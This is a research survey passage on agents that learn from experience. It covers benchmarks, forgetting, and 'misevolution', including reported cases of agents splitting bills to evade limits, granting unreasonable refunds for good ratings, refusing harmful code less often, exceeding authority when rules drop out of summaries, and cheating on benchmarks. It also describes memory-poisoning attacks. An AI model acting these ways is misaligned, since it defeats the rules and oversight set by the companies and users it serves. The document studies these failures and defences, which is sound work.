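Agents can improve much more when they repeat exactly the same task. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had agents play text adventures that restarted from the same position after each attempt. It measured the average share of the maximum score over all attempts, so an agent that improved early scored higher than one that improved late.

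EvoTest changes most of the agent between attempts. A second model reads the whole transcript and proposes new versions of the agent's instructions, its settings, such as how random its choices are, and the code that decides when to consult memory. The system also records which actions raised the score in which situations. It then chooses a version to play next by comparing

average score + β√(ln *N* / (1 + *n*))

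*N* is the number of attempts so far, *n* is the number made with that version, and β sets how much to favour versions with little testing. The rule gives new versions a chance without abandoning a good one because another had a single lucky result.

The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player and o3 as the model that proposed changes, both since superseded.

| Game | No learning | Best other method | EvoTest |
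|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Library | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Zork 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Zork 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Balances | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Temple | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

EvoTest averaged 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the next best method, but about three-quarters of that lead came from Detective and Library. On Detective, its score fell to 0.52 when the system could not rewrite the instructions and to 0.68 when it picked versions greedily. Each update took 20 to 30 seconds, while retraining a model's weights took 5 to 10 minutes on four H100 processors.

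Each game restarts identically, so a record of the moves that earned points can serve as a partial solution. The test therefore shows that an agent can get better at one game, but not that playing Detective would help it with Zork. The nearest equivalent for an office agent would be filing the same claim repeatedly.

### Training a model to explore: LaMer

Most learning agents use models whose training rewarded success on a single attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model to use several attempts well. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at each training task, with a written reflection after each failure. Success earns 1 point on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, leaving aside a smaller discount for the steps within an attempt. A failed first attempt can therefore earn credit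 if it uncovers something that makes the second succeed.

The researchers compared LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested. Both started from Qwen3-4B, a very small model. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved within one and three attempts.

| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
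| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse on the first attempt in two of the three environments, but gained much more from later attempts. It would therefore suit an agent that can retry without harm, such as one searching a shop, better than one that sends payments. Training also took about twice as long, because each attempt depended on the one before.

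LaMer also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, the researchers trained on four of the six types of chore and tested on the other two. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and on 50.2% of tasks with two objects, compared with 36.0%. But this is an improvement in the trained model. In use, LaMer adapts between attempts at the same task and keeps nothing for the next task.

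### Repeated and unseen puzzles: Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured memory for old tasks separately from performance on new ones. It used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the agent must work out from examples a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The agent sees 25 puzzles eight times each, with a new grid every time, so it can reuse the rule but not an old answer. Other puzzles come in between, with gaps of up to 141 instances before a puzzle returns.

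The agent has a budget of 16 points per puzzle. Each example uses 1 point and so does each wrong answer, up to eight of each, and failing the puzzle counts as using all 16. An agent that needs three examples and gives one wrong answer before it succeeds therefore uses 4 points, or 25% of its budget.

After 200 instances, the researchers freeze whatever the agent has learned. They test it on 100 new grids from the familiar puzzles and on 100 puzzles it has never seen. A second copy of the agent, with its memory wiped before every instance, takes the same tests. The share of feedback that learning saves is

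*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀

where *U*₀ is the average budget used by the wiped copy and *U* is the average used by the learning agent. If the wiped copy uses 40% and the learning agent 30%, *S* is 0.25. The table gives *S* for several systems on two fairly small, recent models.

| Model and system | Familiar puzzles | Unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes the agent chose to keep | 0.25 | 0.08 |
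| GLM-5.3 Flash, old examples replayed automatically | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, told to test and save programs | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, automatic library of programs | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, notes the agent chose to keep | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, old examples replayed automatically | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained on GLM's replies | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The first row combines three complete runs, and each other row shows one. Those three runs gave 0.12, 0.29 and 0.37 on familiar puzzles. The interval for the lowest included zero, so that run alone could have suggested that the notes did nothing. GLM's notes saved less than a simple program that kept the examples it had already paid for.

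Lenton and colleagues traced much of GLM's weak result to retrieval. The agent ran in prime-agent, a program that manages a model's tools and memory, and stored a correct description of the rule for every puzzle. But prime-agent showed the model only six entries and chose them before it had information about which puzzle came next. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns (26%), about what picking six of 25 rules at random would give (24%). Each puzzle had an identifying label, so the program could have looked up the rule directly, which is seldom possible with office tasks.

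Better default instructions would also have helped. The researchers ran GPT-6 Luna, a more capable recent model, in prime-agent and two similar programs, and found no measurable saving on familiar puzzles in any of the three. In prime-agent, notes lasted beyond the session only if the model marked them as global, which it never did. When the researchers told the model to write a program for each puzzle, test it on the examples, save it and reuse it, the savings rose to between 0.62 and 0.72.

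Those programs saved a lot on repeated puzzles but hardly helped with unseen ones. On unseen puzzles, GLM's ordinary notes produced a small saving, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.12 after many additional tests. Changing Qwen's weights, by training it on replies GLM wrote for situations Qwen had reached, produced a larger saving of 0.29. Training on two users' puzzles instead of one user's raised the saving to 0.40, but training on four users' puzzles didn't raise it further.

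Part of that training taught Qwen how to operate prime-agent. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles with prime-agent and 31 with a simpler program. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles. But it learned by copying a stronger model, and the researchers' attempts to train it without one failed, so the result doesn't show that an agent can make the same progress from its own experience.

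The study has other limits. It mostly uses small models on the easiest ARC puzzles, and some of prime-agent's built-in skills did not load during the tests. Claude also wrote most of the code, ran the analyses and drafted the paper, which the first author then rewrote. The researchers published the code and the records of every run, so others can check the results.

### Losing old abilities

An agent can improve on current tasks while getting worse at earlier ones, even if its weights never change. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested three methods on four streams of tasks whose topics or procedures changed over time. One method was ReasoningBank, and the other two rewrite an agent's instructions or workspace. Overall performance improved on most streams, but the methods that adapted more also lost more of what they had learned. A change to shared instructions affects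 every task, including those it was not meant for.

*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports an extreme case of forgetting. After coding agents adapted themselves to SWT-Bench, which involves writing tests that reveal bugs, they could solve almost none of the tasks in SWE-Bench, which involves fixing bugs. Keeping lessons outside the weights makes them easier to restore, but it doesn't prevent this kind of forgetting. Researchers can detect it only by retesting the agent on earlier tasks.

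## How accumulated lessons can make an agent less safe

An agent can become less cautious as it learns. Suppose the expense agent receives an 84-euro dinner bill without guest names. It splits the bill into two claims of 42 euros, both below the 50-euro threshold, and the form accepts them. The outcome signal is positive, so the agent stores a lesson to split large restaurant bills. Nobody asked the agent to break a rule, but it has learned to get around one. Researchers call this misevolution, meaning a harmful change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its own learning rather than from an attacker.

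### Fewer refusals and more refunds

The term comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), who studied in *Your Agent May Misevolve* what happens when agents accumulate memories but keep the same weights. One agent they tested, SE-Agent, distils strategies from its past attempts at programming tasks. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, it spent three rounds fixing bugs from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, taken from another benchmark, RedCode-Gen.

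| | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. Its refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and the reminder to treat its memories as references and make its own decision recovered 12.5 of those points.

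The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, so the agent didn't need harmful examples to become less careful. But it was compared with an agent that had no strategies, so part of the drop may have come from having a long block of programming advice in the context, which could make a harmful request look like another coding job. Comparing it with an agent given equally long notes on an unrelated subject would have separated the two effects.

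Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had earned good feedback in the past in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested did so. A reminder like the one above reduced the average rate of such choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

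These models are now out of date. The researchers also wrote the histories themselves, so the results show how a model responds to a record that favours a bad shortcut, but not how often an agent would build up such a record.

In another test, an agent running on the older Qwen2.5-72B model built its own record over 100 simulated rounds of customer service. The researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. As with the lessons from chance failures, a single outcome changed later decisions.

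The test used only ten requests, so each one moves the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points, and another simulation might have collapsed earlier, later or not at all. Round 60 therefore has no special meaning. But a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning, which is a problem for any company that checks its agent only before deployment.

A later report, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. The researchers found that agents still exploited shortcuts from memory at "non-negligible levels", and that safety reminders gave "only superficial protection". Several of them also worked on the earlier study, so this is not independent confirmation.

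### Why success alone wears limits down

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, trace the problem to the rule by which many agents decide what to remember:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {(*q*ₜ, *s*ₜ) : *r*ₜ > δ}

Here *M*ₜ is the store at task *t*, *q*ₜ is the task, *s*ₜ is the strategy the agent used, *r*ₜ is its score and δ is the pass mark. The agent keeps a strategy if its score is high enough, whether or not the strategy respected a limit. Splitting the bill and asking for the guests' names would therefore both be kept if finance accepts the claims.

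A simple calculation shows when this does harm. Let *x* be the share of attempts that use a shortcut, *a* the shortcut's success rate and *b* the success rate of the proper method. The share of shortcuts among the stored lessons is then

*x*′ = *xa* / [*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*]

Suppose the expense agent splits bills in 10% of its attempts and asks for names in the rest. Splitting works 95% of the time, while asking works 70% of the time because some employees never reply. If the agent stores lessons only from successful attempts, about 13% of the first batch will recommend splitting. If it then splits bills as often as its lessons recommend, and each new batch replaces the last, the share of lessons recommending splitting reaches 70% after ten batches.

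If the two methods succeeded equally often, the share would stay at 10%. Nothing would reinforce obeying the limit, but the agent wouldn't drift away from it either. The agent drifts when a limit makes success harder, as many limits do, because people rarely forbid things that wouldn't work anyway.

Cheng and colleagues write that, in the extreme case, untrustworthy strategies could fill almost the entire store. They measured a milder and less regular decline.

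### Trust-Memevo and TAME

Those measurements come from Trust-Memevo, a benchmark in which agents learn from harmless tasks in science, mathematics, tool use and programming. After each task, the agent learns only whether its answer was correct. At set points, the researchers freeze the agent's stored lessons and ask it between 298 and 946 separate questions, depending on the subject. The questions test safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, although not every subject includes all five.

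The researchers compared their own memory method, TAME, with existing ones and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which the agent behaved acceptably, first with an empty store and then at the end of learning.

| Model and subject | ReasoningBank, empty | ReasoningBank, end | TAME, empty | TAME, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, science | 80.2 | 79.9 | 82.3 | 81.6 |
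| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 55.0 | 50.7 | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, tool use | 77.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, programming | 46.2 | 39.5 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2, science | 81.3 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.2, mathematics | 69.0 | 67.3 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.2, tool use | 75.8 | 58.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2, programming | 84.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 84.7 |

ReasoningBank's score fell in all eight cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but GPT-5.2's tool use accounted for just over half of the total loss. Two other memory methods had more mixed results, and across all three methods the score fell in 18 of 24 cases and rose in six. Lessons stored from harmless tasks therefore often made these agents somewhat less trustworthy, but how much the score changed depended heavily on the subject and the model.

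A memory method can also change behaviour before it stores anything, because it adds its own instructions. GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% on the science questions without memory and 81.3% with ReasoningBank before it had stored any lessons. Even after the decline to 79.8%, the agent with memory still did better than the one without.

TAME adds a second model role, an evaluator. After each task, the evaluator rates how much every retrieved lesson contributed to the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then updates the lesson's usefulness *Q*, which starts at 0.5:

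*Q*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *Q* + 0.2*c*(*r* − *Q*)

Here *c* is the contribution, and *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lesson's usefulness rises to 0.58 if it contributed 0.8 to a success, and falls to 0.42 if it contributed 0.8 to a failure. The agent retrieves the lessons with the highest *Q* among those that resemble the new task. The evaluator also gives each new lesson a note about the risks of reusing it, and the agent reads the note with the lesson.

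This design doesn't fully solve the original problem, because *Q* still depends only on success. The lesson about splitting bills would rise in the ranking each time finance accepted the claims, and only the attached note would discourage the agent from using it.

There is little evidence that the notes work. When Cheng and colleagues removed them from TAME with GPT-5.2, the science score fell from 80.9% to 80.2% at the first checkpoint, a difference of about seven questions, and did not change at the second. TAME as a whole lost an average of only 1.1 percentage points during learning, compared with ReasoningBank's 4.2, but it is unclear which part of the design explains the smaller loss.

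TAME's task performance was better than ReasoningBank's in 10 of 16 combinations of model and task set, equal in one and worse in five. With GPT-5.2, TAME scored 73.3% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with ReasoningBank's 58.7%. Its largest loss was on difficult science questions, where it scored 63.3% compared with 66.0%. GPT-5.2 was weak at tool use with every memory method, completing 44.0% of those tasks with TAME compared with 48.6% without memory. The evaluator's ratings and notes also require more model calls.

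In programming, a separate safety filter on ReasoningBank protected Qwen better than TAME did. The filter raised the final trust score from 39.5% to 76.9%, compared with 52.2% for TAME, and lowered programming performance by only one or two points. But on one set of science questions, accuracy was 75.0% with the filter and 87.5% without it. A company could accept the loss in performance for an agent that writes code, but perhaps not for one that answers technical questions.

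### Preferences that become standing orders

Lessons about a person can cause harm when an agent applies them in the wrong setting. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who skims novels. An agent that remembers this habit may choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalogue, even though the user never asked for less careful work.

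To test this, the researchers wrote 105 professional scenarios. Each agent handled them with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's private life, or with memories that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift. A fixed rule identified which critical settings were worse than in the run without memories. Depending on the model, 5 to 12% of the settings got worse with neutral memories, and 38 to 83% got worse with trait memories.

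All eight models were affected: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 3.3 70B. Some were among the leading models in early 2026, but newer versions have since replaced most of them.

The scenarios are a deliberate worst case, because another model revised each one several times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave agents trait memories written for a different scenario, with no wording in common, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. Tailored wording therefore accounts for much of the effect in some models, and the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary memories cause such mistakes.

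Memory software can make an agent less safe by removing the context in which a person said something. In one study, three memory systems decided what to store from simulated conversations. They often turned a preference about someone's private life into a general instruction. For example, a remark that someone books the cheapest flights for holidays could become "prefers the cheapest option". An agent that later chooses a backup plan for customer data could not tell that the preference was about holidays.

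An experiment on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B supports this explanation. The trait memories shifted that activity in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or thrifty. When the researchers shifted the activity in the opposite direction, the model chose the right value in 49 of 66 cases that had gone wrong.

Dabas and colleagues also scanned the descriptions of 6,062 real tools that agents can use, and a language model flagged 608 of them (10%) for having settings that could drift. One such setting controls whether a project on the software platform GitLab is private or public. In a simulator that used copies of the tool descriptions, a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a private project public. No real project was exposed.

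They then tried to cause drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 840 tools are susceptible, and the scan missed roughly 330 of them. The estimate of 330 is very uncertain because it rests on three cases. "Susceptible" means only that a determined tester could cause drift in GPT-5.2, not that the tools have caused harm in use.

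Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A filter for removing irrelevant memories worked perfectly on the original scenarios, where private life and work were completely separate. On 50 harder cases, it let through 10% of the irrelevant memories and removed 39% of the relevant ones, so it would discard many lessons that the agent needs.

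### Limits that disappear from summaries

An agent can also become less safe when it forgets a limit on what it may do. Long sessions eventually fill the context window, so many systems replace the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary may keep the agent's task but omit its restrictions. Compaction differs from learning across tasks, but a consolidation pass that shortens stored lessons carries the same risk.

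*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine simulated tasks. In one task, a company rule forbids emails to outside addresses, and a user later asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. The table shows how often each model broke the rules, and each number in it is based on 27 runs.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | Rule given, then history summarized |
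|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek broke the rules more often after a summary than when it had never received the rules. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal, but the difference is six runs out of 27 and could be due to chance.

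Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules that a particular company might set, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Training already makes models reluctant to violate the general norms. The expense agent's guest rule exists only in the text that finance gave it, so it would belong to the first, more vulnerable group.

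To test whether the length of the history was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 the full 5,900-token text, and the model broke no rules. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke that rule 60% of the time. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the rate returned to zero. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM kept the rules well when it worked from its own summaries but broke them in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's.

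Chen deliberately used short summaries. When summaries could be up to 300 words long, they kept 88% of the rules, and agents broke the rules 7% of the time. With a 15-word limit, they kept 23%, and violations rose to 28%. On the company-specific tasks, violations rose by 45 points when the rule was a memory entry, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which the software preserved. Copying the rule word for word into the context after every summary also kept violations at zero and added only about 47 tokens.

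Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied what agents do once a limit is missing. Their simulated tasks always had a permitted solution, but in some versions a forbidden action was available too. For example, an agent could prepare to return a website to an earlier version, but had to wait for someone's approval before making the switch. Across six kinds of work, agents exceeded their authority in

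- 9% of runs when the limits were visible and a forbidden action was available,
- 55% when the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available,
- 0% when no forbidden action was available, with or without the limits.

In four other kinds of work, chosen because violations had been common there, the violation rate was 87% when the summary omitted the limits and 0% when it kept them. The limits were left out deliberately, so these figures show what can happen without them, but not how often limits are left out in practice.

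The researchers tested recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7 and a preview of Tencent's HY4. In a wider test with the limits missing, HY4 exceeded its authority in 30% of runs, GPT-5.6 Luna in 62% and MiniMax in 92%. An agent that has lost a rule can only break it unintentionally. Some models stopped anyway out of caution, but a company can't rely on that caution in place of its rules.

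### Evidence from real use

All the violations above took place in simulations. The best evidence from real work comes from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which examined 44 sessions between programmers and Claude Code. The study used one language model to find 269 instructions that users had given before a summary, and another to check which of them the summaries kept. The summaries lost 19% of the instructions, or 24.5% with a different judge.

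| Type of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An agent can often tell from its files what it was building, but a request to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation. Summaries therefore lose restrictions in ordinary use, not only under Chen's tight word limits. But the researchers didn't track what the agents did next, so the sessions don't show how often a lost instruction led to damage.

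The controlled tests used four models that were among the leaders in early 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the slightly older GPT-5.3-Codex. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules. They could not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. Although the models were told to include constraints in their summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The first summary in a run omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two.

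Agents in these runs began cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules do not explain why they started. The cheating could even have contributed to the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in its summary. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, earlier and more frequent summaries made little difference to task scores, so a developer who watches only those scores could miss the loss of the rules. Similarly, a memory that stores whatever succeeds does not select for keeping these rules.

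Liu and colleagues monitored another real setting, Moltbook, an online community where AI agents post and reply to one another. The agents took in what others had written, which could have changed their behaviour, but the researchers saw signs that their safety did not get worse. Exposure to other agents' posts alone is evidently not enough to make an agent unsafe.

### Memory poisoning

An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses through memory poisoning, which means putting misleading content into the store so that the agent later acts on it. Dabas and colleagues warn that someone with write access to an agent's memory could cause unsafe actions by adding entries that look like ordinary personal preferences rather than commands.

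The harm may come long after the attack. Suppose an attack in March puts a false lesson about which payments need approval into a company's store of lessons, and the agent first handles such a payment in June. A reviewer in March would find a new note but no harmful action, and by June the payment would agree with the agent's own records. To see the problem, someone has to connect the two events, which requires a record of where the lesson came from and which actions relied on it. If the company deletes transcripts after 60 days, the record from March will be gone by June.

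The delay also gives a false lesson time to look reliable. Between March and June, the agent may retrieve it for dozens of tasks that would have succeeded anyway. A system that ranks lessons by past success would then rank it higher, and one that deletes lessons with poor results would keep it. The agent may also write new lessons based on the false one, much as it copies retrieved errors into later work, and these would remain even if the original were deleted.

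Checking one step at a time can also miss a wrong rule that the agent learns from a series of correct decisions. Suppose finance accepts taxi claims of up to 20 euros without receipts. The expense agent files twelve such claims, for between 8 and 19 euros, and finance rightly accepts every one. The agent then writes the lesson "Taxis need no receipt" and applies it to a 140-euro ride from the airport.

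This can happen by accident or deliberately. Either way, a checker that examines the twelve claims one by one will find nothing wrong, and none of the experiences behind the lesson is false. To catch the mistake before the airport ride, a reviewer would have to compare the lesson's wording with the range of cases behind it and notice that no fare had been above 19 euros.

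## Testing, limiting and undoing what an agent has learned

Another way to catch a mistaken lesson like "Taxis need no receipt" is to check a prediction that follows from it. If the lesson is right, finance will accept the next taxi claim without a receipt, whatever the fare. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes StepLearn, a method that tests lessons this way.

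### How StepLearn tests a lesson

Most memory systems write lessons after a whole attempt at a task, or episode. StepLearn can write one after a single action:

1. A program compares the situation before and after each action. It looks for a new page, an error, a reward, or two steps in a row without progress.
2. If it finds one of these, a small second model writes at most one lesson, with a condition, a policy and a predicted effect. A program must be able to check the effect, for example by looking for a change of web address.
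3. One copy of the lesson can guide the agent from the next step until the episode ends.
4. A second copy becomes a candidate that the agent can't see. When the agent chooses the same type of action in a similar context in a later episode, the program freezes the candidate's prediction, lets the action run and compares the two.
5. If enough predictions come true, the candidate moves to lasting memory.

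After the rejected dinner claim, the expense agent might write a lesson with a condition (the bill is from a restaurant), a policy (list the guests) and a predicted effect (the form will accept the claim). It could correct the dinner claim straight away, but could not use the lesson for another employee's lunch until the prediction had proved correct elsewhere.

Let *n* be the number of later episodes that gave a clear verdict on a lesson, and *n*⁺ the number that supported it. StepLearn promotes the lesson when

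*n*⁺ ≥ 2 and *n*⁺ ≥ 0.67*n*

Two successes out of two are enough, but a lesson that has failed once needs three successes, because two out of three is slightly below the required 0.67. Each episode counts at most once, and the episodes that produced the lesson don't count. StepLearn rejects a candidate that has failed at least twice and more often than it has succeeded.

### Results over five rounds

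Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite and 134 from ALFWorld. The agents attempted every task five times. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts across all five rounds with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The even smaller GPT-5.4-nano wrote the lessons.

| Version | WebArena-Lite | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| EvoTest | 55.6 | 71.3 |
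| StepLearn | 59.9 | 84.0 |
| StepLearn, lessons written only after each episode | 56.6 | 81.6 |
| StepLearn, no use of new lessons within the episode | 56.8 | 81.8 |
| StepLearn, no removal of unhelpful lessons | 57.0 | 76.4 |

StepLearn beat EvoTest, which rewrites much of the agent between attempts, by about 33 successes in 775 attempts on WebArena-Lite and 85 in 670 on ALFWorld. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it led by less, 2.2 and 4.2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

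StepLearn was already ahead in the first round, by 3.2 points on WebArena-Lite and 16.4 on ALFWorld, so repeating the tasks doesn't explain its lead. It is harder to tell how much of its score came from learning, because none of the ablations switches off all learning at once. Even the worst ablation scored 76.4% on ALFWorld. StepLearn's agent also had a scratchpad and written advice on finding and moving household objects, and it is unclear whether the agent without learning had them. As in the Salesforce tests, a better agent program may account for part of the difference.

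The ablations also don't include a run without the hidden test, so they don't show whether waiting for confirmation produced better lessons. On WebArena-Lite, the agent could read up to two successful trajectories that had not gone through the test. A method that succeeded by luck could therefore still carry over to later tasks.

There is better evidence for monitoring lessons after promotion. With the removal of unhelpful lessons turned off, ALFWorld success fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. But the removal rule is lenient, since on WebArena-Lite it apparently drops a lesson only after eight uses with a success rate below 25%. An agent that normally succeeds 60% of the time could keep a lesson that had halved its success rate to 30%.

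The calls that wrote lessons accounted for little of the cost, at $1.70 of the $31.10 spent on WebArena-Lite and $1.80 of the $48.60 on ALFWorld. EvoTest cost $85.20 on WebArena-Lite and $61.20 on ALFWorld.

### Why a correct prediction is weak evidence

Suppose a system promotes a lesson after at least two supporting episodes and requires 80% of its predictions to be right. Now take a useless lesson whose predicted effect happens half the time anyway. The chance that it is right twice in a row, and so gets promoted after two trials, is 0.5² = 25%. If it fails once in the first two trials, it needs four successes out of five. It can get there by failing first and then succeeding four times, or by succeeding, failing and then succeeding three times. Each sequence has a probability of 1/32, so by the fifth trial the chance of promotion is

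25% + 2 × 3.125% ≈ 31%

With StepLearn's actual threshold of 67%, three successes out of four are enough, and the chance reaches 37.5% by the fourth trial. Requiring five supporting episodes at 80% precision would cut it to 3% after five trials and 11% after six. But a useful lesson about a rare task would take much longer to meet that requirement.

Many effects happen far more than half the time. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, StepLearn learns to click the account link in an online shop and predicts that the web address will change and the agent will make progress. Clicking a link usually changes the address, so that part of the prediction will nearly always be right. A fairer test would check whether the effect is more common with the lesson than without it.

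Hiding the candidate can also cause StepLearn to misjudge it, because StepLearn matches it to later actions by context and type of action without checking whether the agent followed it. An expense agent that can't see the guest lesson may submit more dinners without names and have them rejected. Those rejections could count against the lesson even though they support it, while an accepted 4-euro coffee could count in its favour.

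The rules for predictions that are still open when an episode ends also favour promotion. Task success counts as support for the lesson, but task failure counts against it only if the agent got stuck in a loop.

A lesson may recommend something the agent is not allowed to do, even if following the lesson causes the predicted effect. If the agent splits a large restaurant bill, the form will accept both claims as predicted, so more trials would only make that lesson look better.

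### Trying tasks with and without the lesson

Researchers can measure a lesson's effect by having the agent do comparable tasks with and without it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Should Agents Remember?* before they accept a lesson. They use 8 tasks that the lesson should help with, 16 that might show it is too broad, and 16 that the agent can already do. The lesson has to raise the average score on the first set by at least 3 points, fail on no more than 5% of the second, and lower the score on the third by no more than 1 point. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so the lesson can't fail on any task in the second set. For the taxi lesson, a 140-euro ride would be a good task to include in that set.

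In one run, this procedure admitted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the first set but failed, on average, on 23% of the counterexamples. A test for improvement alone would have admitted those too. When Tang and colleagues left out the counterexamples, the share of admitted lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. When they left out the tasks the agent could already do, the damage to old abilities rose from 1.3% to 5.2%. Replacing the tests with a language model's opinion lowered success on WebArena from 39.8% to 36.7%. The study used models that are now out of date, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1.

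A lesson that fails on 10% of counterexamples still has a 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% chance of passing all sixteen in the test. The full test also takes 80 runs per lesson, 40 with the lesson and 40 without it. An expense agent would again need a test copy of the finance system.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, measure lessons that are already in the store. They sort them into eight blocks by topic and include each block with a probability of one half on every practice task. The effect of block *j* is

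θⱼ = E[*y* | *j* included] − E[*y* | *j* left out]

where *y* is the score and E is the average. Because chance decides which blocks the agent sees, the tasks with and without a block are otherwise comparable. For tasks that the agent simply passes or fails, the standard error is at most about 1/√*n*, or 5 percentage points after 400 practice attempts. A single lesson seldom changes success that much, which is why the researchers measure whole blocks.

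This method found harm that the agent's own ratings had missed. One rule for AppWorld required the agent to always give a non-empty answer when it finished a task. The model had tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful, yet the block of rules containing it lowered success the most. Many tasks expect no answer, and the recent open model Qwen3.8-27B gave one on 69.0% of those tasks with such rules, compared with 37.5% without them.

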